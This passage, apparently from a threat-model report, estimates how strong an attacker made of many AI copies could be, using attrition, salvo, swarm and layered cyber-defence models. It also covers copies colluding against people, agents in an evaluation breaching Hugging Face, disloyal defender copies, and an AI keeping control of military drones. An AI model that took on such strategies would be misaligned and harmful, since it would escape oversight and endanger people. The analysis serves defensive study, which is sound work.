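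Crawley and Tanaka suggest that if N agents explore different possibilities and pool their results, useful work grows in proportion to N. If every agent can also build on every other agent's discoveries, useful work might grow roughly with N². This gain is distinct from the one in Lanchester's square law. If an analyst assumes that α grows in proportion to N and then applies the square law, strength grows with N³, so the analyst should have separate evidence for each effect.

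Sharing reports also reduces the number of copies an attacker can run. A copy that reads other copies' reports has more text to keep track of, and on Epoch AI's figures, going from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of earlier text cuts the number of copies the same chips can run by a factor of 40. An attacker therefore has to choose between many copies that have little information about each other's work and far fewer copies that have a lot.

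Some evidence suggests that large groups of agents can coordinate an attack. During a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, agents set up a message board, shared their findings about security weaknesses and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The incident doesn't show how much more 700 agents achieved than 70 would have.

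Copies of one model may have fewer rivalries than human soldiers and need less time to understand each other. Karnofsky goes further and assumes that all the copies cooperate against people, so that he can ask what would follow. Estimating a real attacker's strength requires evidence that the copies would pursue the same goal, especially if different companies were running them.

### From headcount to effective numbers

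The steps below convert a count of AI copies into a number an analyst could use in an attrition model. The example starts with 100 million copies, which is within Li and Bye's range for all the world's chips. The other figures are invented.

1. Find out whose computers the headcount assumes, and keep only the share that the attacker could control throughout the conflict. If that is 1%, the ceiling is 1,000,000 copies.

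2. Check the cost of running a copy against the task. If long texts and extra reasoning double the computing power each copy needs, the ceiling falls to 500,000.

3. Count only copies that run at the same time. If the source gives copy-years or equivalent workers, convert them back into copies and put differences in speed and working hours into α.

4. Allow for losses and restarts. If defenders remove 100,000 copies a day and the refill rate is 1, the force settles at 400,000.

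5. Leave out copies that do no damage themselves. If a fifth of them plan, check work or pass on messages, 320,000 remain. The number of robot bodies may set a much lower limit in a physical attack, as layered defences may in a cyberattack.

6. Work out which copies would fail together. If the copies are watching 320,000 separate cameras, the full number may be appropriate. If they all face one obstacle and know only four ways past it, and every copy using the same way succeeds or fails together, they amount to four independent attempts. With a 1% chance each, the chance of getting past is about 4%.

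7. Compare the result with the largest team that anyone has tested on similar work. If that team had 16 agents, an estimate for 320,000 extends the evidence by a factor of 20,000, and the analyst should report this next to the number.

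## Applying the laws to drones and robots

In a physical fight, A is the number of machines the attacker's copies can operate at once. An attacker with 500 copies and 2,000 armed drones has 500 units if each copy can fly only one drone. If each copy can fly ten, the attacker has 2,000 units, because it has only 2,000 drones.

The copies left over can plan routes, choose targets and study the enemy's habits, which may raise each drone's effectiveness, α. Doubling α makes 2,000 drones as strong as about 2,830 under the square law, or 4,000 under the linear law.

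### Testing the attrition conditions

Drones are harder to count in the air than in a warehouse, because some of those in the air may be decoys. An analyst should leave out decoys and any drones that can fly but can't reach a target.

Each armed drone usually adds destructive power because it carries its own weapon. The exception is when all the drones share a weakness. For example, if they use the same radio link and the defender learns to jam it, 2,000 drones may achieve no more than one.

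Lanchester's equations assume that losses build up gradually, but this is often untrue in drone attacks. One-way drones, which destroy themselves when they hit, tend to arrive in waves, and a wave may be over before either side can respond to its losses. A salvo model suits them better.

Running out of units doesn't always mean defeat. A one-way drone is lost whether it succeeds or fails, so an attacker that uses its last drone to destroy the target has won. In a longer war, factories replace losses, and a side runs short when it loses drones faster than it builds them.

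### RAND's case for quantity

Armed forces have long had to choose between a few excellent weapons and many ordinary ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study with seven authors, considers how AI affects that choice. It also covers hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. It advises the US military to look for uses of AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". (Under mission command, senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them.)

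ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the study's argument for mass. An autonomous aircraft doesn't need a cockpit, an ejection seat or a trained pilot, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. Cheap one-way drones can now strike with accuracy that once required an expensive cruise missile.

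The study bases its historical limit on quality on the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. In 1945 it was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D. Under the square law, three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to match it. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage anyone can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

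They then imagine 300 superior aircraft fighting 950 simpler ones. Each superior aircraft is nine times as effective, so under the square law the 300 have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The 950 have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and win with √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, aircraft left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 9 × 300, or 2,700, and 950, so the superior aircraft win with about 194 left.

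ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper force wins "every time", but even under the square law, modest changes to the numbers would reverse the result. If there were 850 simpler aircraft instead of 950, the superior side would win with about 99 left. It would also beat all 950 if its aircraft were eleven times as effective instead of nine. In the general form of the equations, the 950 win only if the exponent m is above about 1.91, close to the square law's value of 2. At 1.5, the value Osipov considered, the superior side wins with about 156 aircraft left.

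Unit effectiveness also differs from a kill ratio. ScienceBlog describes each superior aircraft as able to kill nine for every one lost, a fixed exchange rate that belongs to the linear law. In the square-law battle, the larger side loses 646 aircraft and the smaller side 300, a ratio of about two to one. To work out unit effectiveness from a nine-to-one kill ratio in combat records, an analyst therefore needs to know how many aircraft were fighting on each side. If the superior aircraft achieved that ratio against five times their number, their unit effectiveness under the square law was 45, and the enemy would need nearly seven times as many aircraft to match them.

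### What the cheaper aircraft buy

At RAND's price ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 crewed fighters. Under the square law, those drones defeat 300 fighters at about two-thirds of the fighters' price. Under the linear law, it would take 2,700 drones, which cost as much as 574 fighters, just to match the 300.

RAND's case for drones is stronger if both sides spend the same amount. The price of 300 fighters buys 1,410 drones, which win if m is above about 1.42. That condition is much easier to meet than the 1.91 required in the example of 950 aircraft.

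The purchase price doesn't cover everything needed to use a drone, though. A short-range drone may need a ship or a forward base to get it near the enemy, and someone has to supply and defend that base. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air power research organisation, argues that planners should compare the costs of achieving a result in a campaign instead of the costs of individual aircraft. On that basis, 4.7 is a starting point, and the calculation also has to include range, weapons and losses on the way to the target.

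### The law that air combat follows

Aircraft losses in the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war between the United States and Japan, and the Korean War don't follow the square law, although Lanchester expected concentration to matter especially in the air. Massing aircraft didn't bring the advantage he predicted, and records of individual fights over Vietnam suggest it can even be a disadvantage. One likely reason is that a fighter pilot has to find a particular opponent and get into position to shoot, so much of a large formation has nothing to fire at.

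On this evidence, the linear law is a better starting point for RAND's example, and the 300 superior aircraft would win. Drones might behave differently from the fighters in those wars. If they share sensor data and carry long-range missiles, many could fire at one target without getting behind it. Nobody has records of large battles between such aircraft, so any square-law estimate for them needs support from simulations or trials.

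RAND's conclusions about deception also weaken its argument for quantity. ScienceBlog reports that RAND expects AI to help forces hide, through "fog of war machines" that coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. If both sides hide well, each has to search more for targets, which moves the fight towards the linear law and so favours the 300. But if only the larger force hides well, it has the advantages of an ambush as well as its numbers.

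### Hughes's salvo model

Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out. Warships that carry missiles fight in short bursts, and each side tries to shoot down the other's missiles. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) gives a simple way to calculate the result of such an exchange.

The model gives each unit three values, which *Effects of Lethality in Naval Combat Models* (Armstrong, 2003) defines. Offensive power is the number of well-aimed missiles a unit fires in a salvo. Defensive power is the number of well-aimed incoming missiles it can stop. Staying power is the number of hits needed to put it out of action, even if it doesn't sink.

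Suppose each attacker fires *a* accurate missiles, while each defender can stop *z* and goes out of action after *x* hits. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply *a* by the number of attackers to get the number of accurate missiles in the salvo.
2. Subtract the missiles the defenders can stop, which is *z* times the number of defenders.
3. Divide what remains by *x* to get the number of defenders lost.

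defenders lost = (*a*A − *z*D) / *x*

If the result is negative, the defenders lose nothing, and they can't lose more units than they have. Reversing the roles in the formula gives the attacker's losses. When both sides fire at once, both calculations use the numbers from before the exchange, because a ship that is about to be hit has already launched its missiles. The survivors then start the next exchange.

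For example, ten attacking ships fight ten defending ships, and two hits put any ship out of action. Each attacker fires four missiles and can stop one. Each defender fires two and can stop three. The attackers fire 40 missiles and the defenders stop 30, so ten get through and put five defenders out of action. The defenders fire 20 and the attackers stop ten, so five attackers are also put out of action. The table shows how the result changes with two more or two fewer attackers.

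| Attacking ships | Missiles that reach the defenders | Defenders lost, out of 10 | Attackers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 18 | 9 | 4 |

In the salvo model, a 20% change in the attacker's numbers turns an even fight into a near-total victory or a disastrous defeat. Lanchester's square law is much less sensitive. If 12 ships fight ten equally effective ones to the end under the square law, between six and seven survive. In the salvo model, a single exchange leaves eight of the 12 attackers and one of the ten defenders. The 12 gain so much because the enemy's defences stop most of each salvo, and every missile beyond that gets through.

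Hughes suggests comparing fleets of equal cost by their fractional exchange ratio, because nobody can know in advance how and where the ships will fight. This ratio is the fraction of the enemy's force that a salvo destroys divided by the fraction of one's own force lost. For the attackers in the table, it is 0.13 with eight ships, 1 with ten and 2.7 with 12.

The balance between defensive power and staying power matters too. Suppose the defenders use tougher ships that stop only one missile each but need four hits. Either type takes five accurate missiles to put out of action. Against a salvo of 40, the original fleet loses five ships and the tougher fleet loses between seven and eight. But against a surprise salvo of 20 that neither fleet can intercept, the original fleet loses all ten ships and the tougher fleet loses five.

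The calculation for one-way drones is slightly different because each drone is both the attacking unit and the missile. The attacker loses every drone it launches, so its losses don't depend on the defence. Suppose it launches 100 drones, 80 of which would find their targets, and the defenders can shoot down 60 of those, so 20 get through. If jamming stops a quarter of the 80 from finding their targets, only 60 accurate drones remain, and the defenders can shoot down all of them.

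Jamming also needs separate treatment because its effect may not fall in proportion to the defender's losses. In the salvo model, a fleet that loses half its ships also loses half its defences. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) accepts this for weapons that protect the whole fleet, but not for electronic jamming or chaff, the clouds of reflective strips that confuse radar. A jammer may mislead a similar fraction of incoming drones however many there are, and keep doing so until the enemy destroys it. An analyst could therefore first reduce the number of accurate drones by that fraction, then subtract the number that the guns and missiles can shoot down.

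### Swarm against swarm

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* simulates drones defending one valuable target and includes the units' positions, which Lanchester's laws and the salvo model leave out. The attackers fly towards the target but steer away from nearby defenders, so the defenders can herd them as well as shoot them.

The study's three models give different numbers of defenders needed against 50 attackers because they treat herding differently. In the model that gave 21, defenders that have almost certainly been destroyed keep driving attackers away, which Walton and her co-authors call "ghost herding". Another model reduces each drone's influence as its chance of having survived falls. The third removes that influence altogether once the chance drops to 50%.

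| Weapon range | Dead defenders still herd | Influence fades | Influence stops at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' is 10% longer | 21 | 52 | 65 |
| Defenders' is 10% longer | 21 | 37 | 30 |

In the last column, a small change in weapon range cuts the number of defenders needed by more than half. That column's model requires the most defenders of the three when the attackers have the longer range, but not when the defenders do, so an analyst can't always treat it as the cautious option. Under the three-to-one rule, 17 defenders could hold off 50 attackers, which is fewer than any of these models requires. But the rule assumes that defenders have cover such as trenches, which drones in open air lack.

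The researchers also compared the models with 200 random simulations that removed drones as they were destroyed. In a battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders with identical weapons, the two models that reduced or removed dead drones' influence came close to the simulations' average result. The ghost-herding model greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival.

This supports the two better models as approximations to the random simulation, but not as predictions of a real battle. The researchers caution that nobody has calibrated the numbers against physical drones, and they assume the defender knows or can estimate the attackers' tactics and weapons. The assumption that attackers avoid defenders may be especially doubtful for expendable machines, which an AI attacker could send straight through the defenders. Herding would then achieve little.

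The simulations also suggest what planning can add. In one, 25 defenders with longer range and twice the rate of fire faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed in place, some attackers got past and destroyed the target. Giving the defenders better flight paths improved the target's chance of survival without more drones or better weapons. Spare AI copies could do this planning, although the gain would depend on having drones to direct.

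### Mass, jamming and production in Ukraine

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* refers to roughly 2,800 documented strikes by Russian Lancet drones in the war in Ukraine up to mid-2024. At $30,000 to $35,000 each, 2,800 Lancets cost $84 million to $98 million, a little more than one F-35 fighter. The targets they destroyed were often worth millions of dollars apiece. But these figures don't give a value for α, because a count of strikes leaves out drones that never reached a target, and a strike doesn't always destroy what it hits.

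Comparisons of cost per strike can mislead as well. Ukraine's small FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, cost about $300 to $500 each and around $1,000 per successful strike. Russia's larger Shahed drones cost about $270,000 per successful strike. But a Shahed can attack a power station far behind the front, which an FPV drone can't reach, so the FPV drone isn't a substitute despite its much lower cost per strike.

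Launching Shaheds in large numbers has helped them get through. Interception rates fell from about 89% to 70% as Russia developed its tactics for overwhelming the defences, so the share getting through rose from about 11% to 30%. The same number of drones could therefore produce nearly three times as many hits. Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming*, however, that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass soldiers and vehicles, but that swarms of drones could make attacks feasible again if commanders have a clear plan for using them.

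Jamming affects where the AI copies have to run. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations. A copy in a distant data centre can't steer a drone without a link, so the drone needs a model small enough to run on its own chips. That model may be much less capable. An estimate that takes A from the number of drones but α from the large model may therefore overstate the drones' skill.

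In a long campaign, production limits the number of drones an attacker can launch, however many AI copies it has. A factory that makes 100 one-way drones a day can support an average of 100 launches a day. The attacker can still choose when to launch them. If the defenders can shoot down 80 drones a day, daily attacks of 100 get 20 through each day, or 140 a week. Saving a week's drones for one attack of 700 gets 620 through, provided the defenders don't increase their capacity in the meantime.

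Even a rich country may struggle to build drones quickly. Small military drones depend on technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The United States pays far more for drones made at home, many of which still contain Chinese parts. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of military AI. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write that the Department of War needs a more agile culture.

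An AI attacker might avoid the cultural problem, but it would still need motors, batteries, explosives and people or robots to assemble them. It could get machines much faster by taking over existing ones. If an army already uses an AI system to fly its drones, the relevant number is how many of those drones the AI could keep using after the army tried to take back control.

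## Estimating the result when attacker and defender both multiply

A defender can also run AI copies and build drones, so an estimate has to allow for growth on both sides. Under Lanchester's square and linear laws, doubling both sides' numbers keeps the force ratio the same and doesn't change who wins, because both strengths grow by the same factor. But a defender often has a limited number of places to protect, and doubling both sides may then change who wins.

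### Why a fixed ratio can mislead

Suppose a country can afford a wall along only half its border, so an invader goes around it. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses this example and compares it with the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that left the Belgian border open in 1940, partly because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

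Deitchman's ambush model, in which only the hidden side can aim, also behaves this way. Slavík and Švígler show that the number of attackers needed to win grows only with the square root of the number of hidden defenders. If 141 attackers are just enough to beat 100 defenders, 283 are just enough to beat 400. So 100 attackers lose to 100 defenders, but 400 attackers beat 400, because the defenders are more crowded and unaimed fire hits more of them.

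Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the fixed ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives an attack's expected success from what each side invests:

expected success = F(A, D)

The investments A and D can be measured in money, troops or another form of capability. Success can be the area captured, the number of flaws found or the chance of reaching a target. The function shows how well an attacker does at a given ratio of A to D, and what ratio it needs for a given result. Both can change as D grows. The rule that attackers must always spend three dollars for each dollar of defence holds only if the required ratio stays the same.

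### Breaking through a defended line

The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that a defender needs a certain density of troops to cover a front. With fewer troops, the attacker can concentrate on the gaps. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues modeled this using several dozen parameters. In their model, increasing the forces on both sides helps the attacker at first and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe reproduce the effect with much simpler mathematics.

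In their model, a line has N points where the attacker could strike. At most M units can usefully fight at one point, because a denser force gets in its own way and makes an easier target for artillery. The attacker loses B units for each defending unit it destroys, and has to destroy all the defenders at a point to get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its D units evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the maximum. The force it can expect to get through is

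E[S] = Σ max(0, Aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

where Aᵢ is the number of attacking units at point i, and Σ means adding up the results for all the points.

Suppose there are 10 points, a two-to-one local requirement (B = 2) and a maximum concentration of 1 unit per point, where one unit might stand for 1,000 robots. If each side has 2 units, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends 1 to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. With 3 units each, the defender has 0.3 at each point. The attacker fills three points, loses 0.6 at each and again gets 1.2 through. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at each point, which is enough to destroy a full unit, so nothing gets through.

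The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the same limits. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread out, but the Allies still took heavy casualties and suffered congestion, particularly on Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Germans could have defended every likely site more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces, and that the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve their aims if both forces had been much smaller.

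### Finding software flaws first

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, so the attacker's expected number of zero days is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender missed:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

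With 10 flaws and an effort of 2 on each side, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses 80% of the total, so the attacker is expected to find 1.6 flaws that the defender missed. This expected number rises to 2.5 when each side's effort is 5, falls back to 1.6 at 8 and reaches zero at 10.

The table applies both formulas to different sizes. The "needed" columns show how much the attacker must invest per unit of defence to get one unit through the line or to expect one zero day.

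| Defender's size or effort | Force through the line, equal sides | Attackers needed per defender | Zero days, equal effort | Attacker's effort needed per unit of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | Impossible | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0 | Impossible | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible | 0 | Impossible |

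In the ground model, the required local ratio is always two to one, but the ratio required over the whole line falls below one to one and then rises until no ratio is enough.

### What produces the rise and fall

Four properties together are enough to produce this pattern:

- **Local defence superiority:** the attacker gains almost nothing at a point that the defender covers fully.
- **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker can cover at least one point much better than the defender does.
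- **Saturation:** with enough investment, the defender covers every point fully.
- **Aggregative success:** a real gain at one point is enough for some overall success, and without a gain anywhere the attack fails.

Missile defence probably lacks saturation. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile defence literature, a ship divides D interceptors evenly among A incoming missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q:

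expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is 0.8 and Q is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors score one hit on average, and 100 against 100 score ten. Hits keep rising because some interceptors always miss. To reach saturation, the ship would have to block every path with interceptors, which would get in each other's way, and it probably couldn't store or launch enough of them.

Defending drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several enemies in turn, so they might fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. If guns or other weapons turn out to be the main defence against swarms, the argument about counter-swarms will matter less.

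### Testing the assumptions

The software model holds only if the number of flaws is finite. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that it is, based on experience with the Firefox browser. In April 2026, Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that defenders can eventually find every flaw, partly because the AI had found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search can't reveal flaws that the searcher can't recognise.

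A high count of fixed flaws doesn't show how many remain. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed across all software in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They add that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches has peaked. If new discoveries kept falling while people searched harder, that would be better evidence that few flaws are left to find.

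The assumption that no new flaws appear is less realistic. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features can introduce flaws, and so can fixes for old ones. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) links AI coding tools to growing security debt, the backlog of postponed security work. If AI doubles the number of flaws each time it doubles both sides' searching, the attacker's 2.5 zero days at an effort of 5 become 5, then 10, and never start to fall. Saturation requires the defender to find flaws faster than its programmers, human or AI, create them.

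The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. By 22 May 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but 97 had confirmed fixes, about 6%. If both sides found all ten flaws in the model and the defender fixed 6%, the attacker could still use 9.4. This was an early count, and AI can also help with repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one part of the Linux kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

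Users then have to install the fixes. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result describes companies that invest in defence as threats grow, and that many companies don't. For those companies, D barely increases while A rises.

Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their models have only one round. They expect that further rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but haven't explored this in depth. In the ground model, the effect of further rounds depends on reserves. Suppose each side has 5 units, and the attacker sends its units through one point in five waves of one unit each. The first wave and the 0.5 defenders there destroy each other, and the other four units get through unopposed unless the defender moves troops to that point between waves.

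In software, further rounds create a different problem, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks, leaving less time to install the fix. Suppose the defender discloses five of ten flaws, and an attacker with an effort of 2 expects to find one of the other five. Against a company that hasn't updated its software, the attacker can expect to use six flaws, the five disclosed and the one it finds itself.

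The defender does better than the assumptions imply if both sides use similar tools, because they are then more likely to find the same flaws. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, lists duplicate reports from people running the same tools. If both sides found flaws in exactly the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with no zero days at any level of effort.

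### If only the attacker multiplies

Holding the defender's effort, D, fixed shows how much the attacker can gain from extra copies alone. With ten flaws and D at 5, the attacker gets 2.5 zero days from an effort of 5 and 5 zero days from an effort of 10. A million units of effort also give 5, because only five flaws are left for the attacker to use. In the ground model, 3 defending units let at most 4 attacking units through in a single round, however many more are waiting.

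Once the attacker has reached such a limit, an analyst learns more from examining the defence than from refining the count of copies. A defender that found eight of the ten flaws, instead of five, would cut the attacker's total from five to two. But missile defence has no such limit. In the earlier example, 100 missiles would score about 46 hits against ten interceptors, but only ten if the interceptors had multiplied too.

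### If the defender can't trust its copies

A defender's copies may be unreliable. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a co-author of a study on how often AI-written patches succeed. If half of all patches fail and nobody notices, a defender that finds and patches all ten flaws leaves five open, and more searching won't help. The defender needs better tests of the patches, preferably ones that don't rely on the model that wrote them.

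Disloyal copies would be worse, since they both reduce D and increase A. Suppose each side has an effort of 8, but a quarter of the defender's copies secretly work for the attacker. The attacker's effort becomes 10 and the defender's 6, which raises the expected number of zero days from 1.6 to 4. In the ground model with 5 units on each side, the defender holds every point if all its units are loyal. If the 0.5 units at one point, a tenth of the defenders, are disloyal and stand aside, a full unit of attackers passes without loss.

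Defenders can still get some use from copies they don't trust, because a person can check a reported flaw by reproducing it. A copy's assurance that no flaws remain is much harder to check. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, so the number of human reviewers may limit D more than the number of copies does.

### When the larger side should concentrate

Garfinkel and Dafoe consider an attacker that uses surprise against an evenly spread defence. Slavík and Švígler study an attacker that already knows how many defenders are at each place and can't move its units once the fighting starts. Their October 2026 results show that the best way to divide a force depends on what its commander wants.

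Suppose 1,000 attackers face posts of 300, 400 and 500 equally effective defenders under the square law. The attacking side would need 1,200 to wipe out all three posts if it fought them at the same time.

| Aim | Best use of 1,000 attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the most defenders | 500 to the largest post, 400 to the middle one, 100 to the smallest | About 917 defenders destroyed |
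| Clear the most posts | Fill the smallest requirements first: 300, then 400 | Two posts cleared |
| Keep the most attackers | All 1,000 to the smallest post | About 954 attackers survive |

Sending everyone to the smallest post also gives the best ratio of enemy losses to own losses, about 6.5 to one, but it leaves 900 defenders untouched.

The advice changes when the attacker must clear every post and has enough units to do so. Under the square law, it keeps the most survivors by dividing its units in proportion to what each post requires. With 1,300 attackers, that means sending about 325, 433 and 542, which leaves 500 survivors. Sending the bare minimum to the two smaller posts and 600 to the largest leaves only about 332. Under the linear law, any division that is sufficient at every post leaves 100.

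Choosing which posts to wipe out for the greatest enemy losses is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This gives a defender little protection, because Slavík and Švígler provide an exact method for whole numbers. Its running time grows with the number of attackers times the square of the number of posts. For 1,000 posts and a million attackers, that is roughly a trillion basic steps, which one computer can manage.

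An attacker that can cheaply replace its machines has less reason to care how many survive. If it can beat every post, it gains little by concentrating its forces, and attacking all the posts at once stops the defender from moving reserves between them.

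## Estimating cyberattacks by many AI copies

Break-ins to computer networks don't meet most of the four attrition conditions. An analyst can count the copies taking part, but their losses don't show who is winning, because a failed attempt seldom destroys the copy that made it and the attacker can restart any copy the defender shuts down. The defender can lose everything that matters in one successful break-in while nearly all its computers are still running. If every copy relies on the same software flaw, a single update that closes it can stop them all, however many there are.

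Extra copies don't reliably add strength either. Copies of a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, usually all succeed or all fail against a given target because they all try the same thing. AI could change this by making each attempt different. For this case, Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates the chance that at least one attack gets through all the target's defences, rather than counting surviving units.

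Force ratios aren't much help for estimating these attacks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, contrasts the three-to-one rule with the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. He collects nine arguments for that belief and nine against it. For instance, attackers choose the target and the time, but defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. He concludes that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will help. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) describes another approach, a US Navy-funded computer model built specifically for cyber combat.

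### Attempts that don't learn

Organisations usually protect a network with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and software that looks for unusual activity. In Lohn's simplest model, *p* is the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt. Here *m* stands for the number of layers and K for the number of attempts, although both letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. The calculation has three steps:

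1. One attempt gets past all the layers with probability p^m.
2. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p^m)^K.
3. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − p^m)^K

When the chance of a breach is small, it is close to K × p^m, where K is the number of attempts, m is the number of layers, and *p* is the chance that each layer fails. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of a breach, while each new layer multiplies it by *p*. In one of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43% of the time. At that rate, ten layers keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts. Against a million times as many attempts, 27 layers keep it slightly lower than that.

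Lohn gives every layer the same *p*, which is cautious if the average is right. If one of two layers always fails and the other never does, the average failure rate is 50%, but no attack gets through.

Assuming that the layers fail independently is less cautious. Under that assumption, an attacker facing 15 layers that each let 5% of attempts through would need more than 10^19 attempts on average. If the attacker has stolen an administrator's account that controls ten of those layers, only five remain, and the average falls to about three million. An analyst should therefore count only the layers that would have to fail separately, which may be far fewer than the security products a company has bought.

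### Slowing an attacker down

A layer can be useful even if every attacker eventually gets past it, because the delay gives defenders time to notice the attack. In Lohn's model of this strategy, the chance that one attack gets through *m* layers undetected is e^(−λτm), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an attacker and τ is the time it takes to get past one layer. If detection takes as long on average as getting past a layer, λτ is 1, and 21 layers keep the chance of a breach below 0.1% against a million attacks. Against a trillion attacks, 35 layers do the same.

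The result is much more sensitive to the two sides' relative speed. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, λτ stays at 1, but the attackers can make twice as many attacks in the same period, so with 21 layers the chance of a breach rises from about 0.08% to 0.15%. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ falls to 0.5, and even the original million attacks would produce about 28 breaches on average.

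It isn't clear that AI will speed up attacks this much. Lohn points out that computers already scan networks automatically, and that a phishing message can't work until an employee reads it. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow them further by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

### Attackers that keep their gains

An attacker that remembers what worked can break layers of defense one at a time instead of getting past them all in a single attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer, and a broken layer stays open to that attacker. On average, 19 attempts fail before one succeeds. For m layers and a success probability of p per attempt, the average number of failures is m(1 − p)/p. With 15 layers, the attacker fails an average of 285 times before breaking them all, while an attacker that starts from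 scratch each time needs more than 10^19 attempts on average.

The defender then depends on catching the attacker before it gets through. In Lohn's model, the defender removes any attacker it detects and repairs all the layers that attacker had broken. If each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, an attacker stays undetected through 285 attempts with probability 0.95^285, or about 1 in 2.2 million. Lohn calculates that among 100,000 separate campaigns, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 5%.

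That figure is far too low, because the calculation assumes every campaign needs the average number of attempts. Some need far fewer, and these are the most likely to escape detection. A more accurate method calculates the chance that the attacker breaks each layer before getting caught. On each attempt, the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance (95% of 5%) of failing and getting caught, so it breaks the layer first about 51% of the time.

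The chance of winning 15 of these races in a row is about 1 in 22,000, a hundred times higher than Lohn's figure. Among 100,000 campaigns, between four and five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is about 99%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take 22 layers instead of 15.

The table shows the chance of at least one success in 100,000 campaigns when the defender doubles one part of its defence.

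| Defence | Every campaign needs the average number of attempts | Some campaigns get lucky |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 layers | 2 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| Layers half as likely to break per attempt | 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| 10% detection | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |

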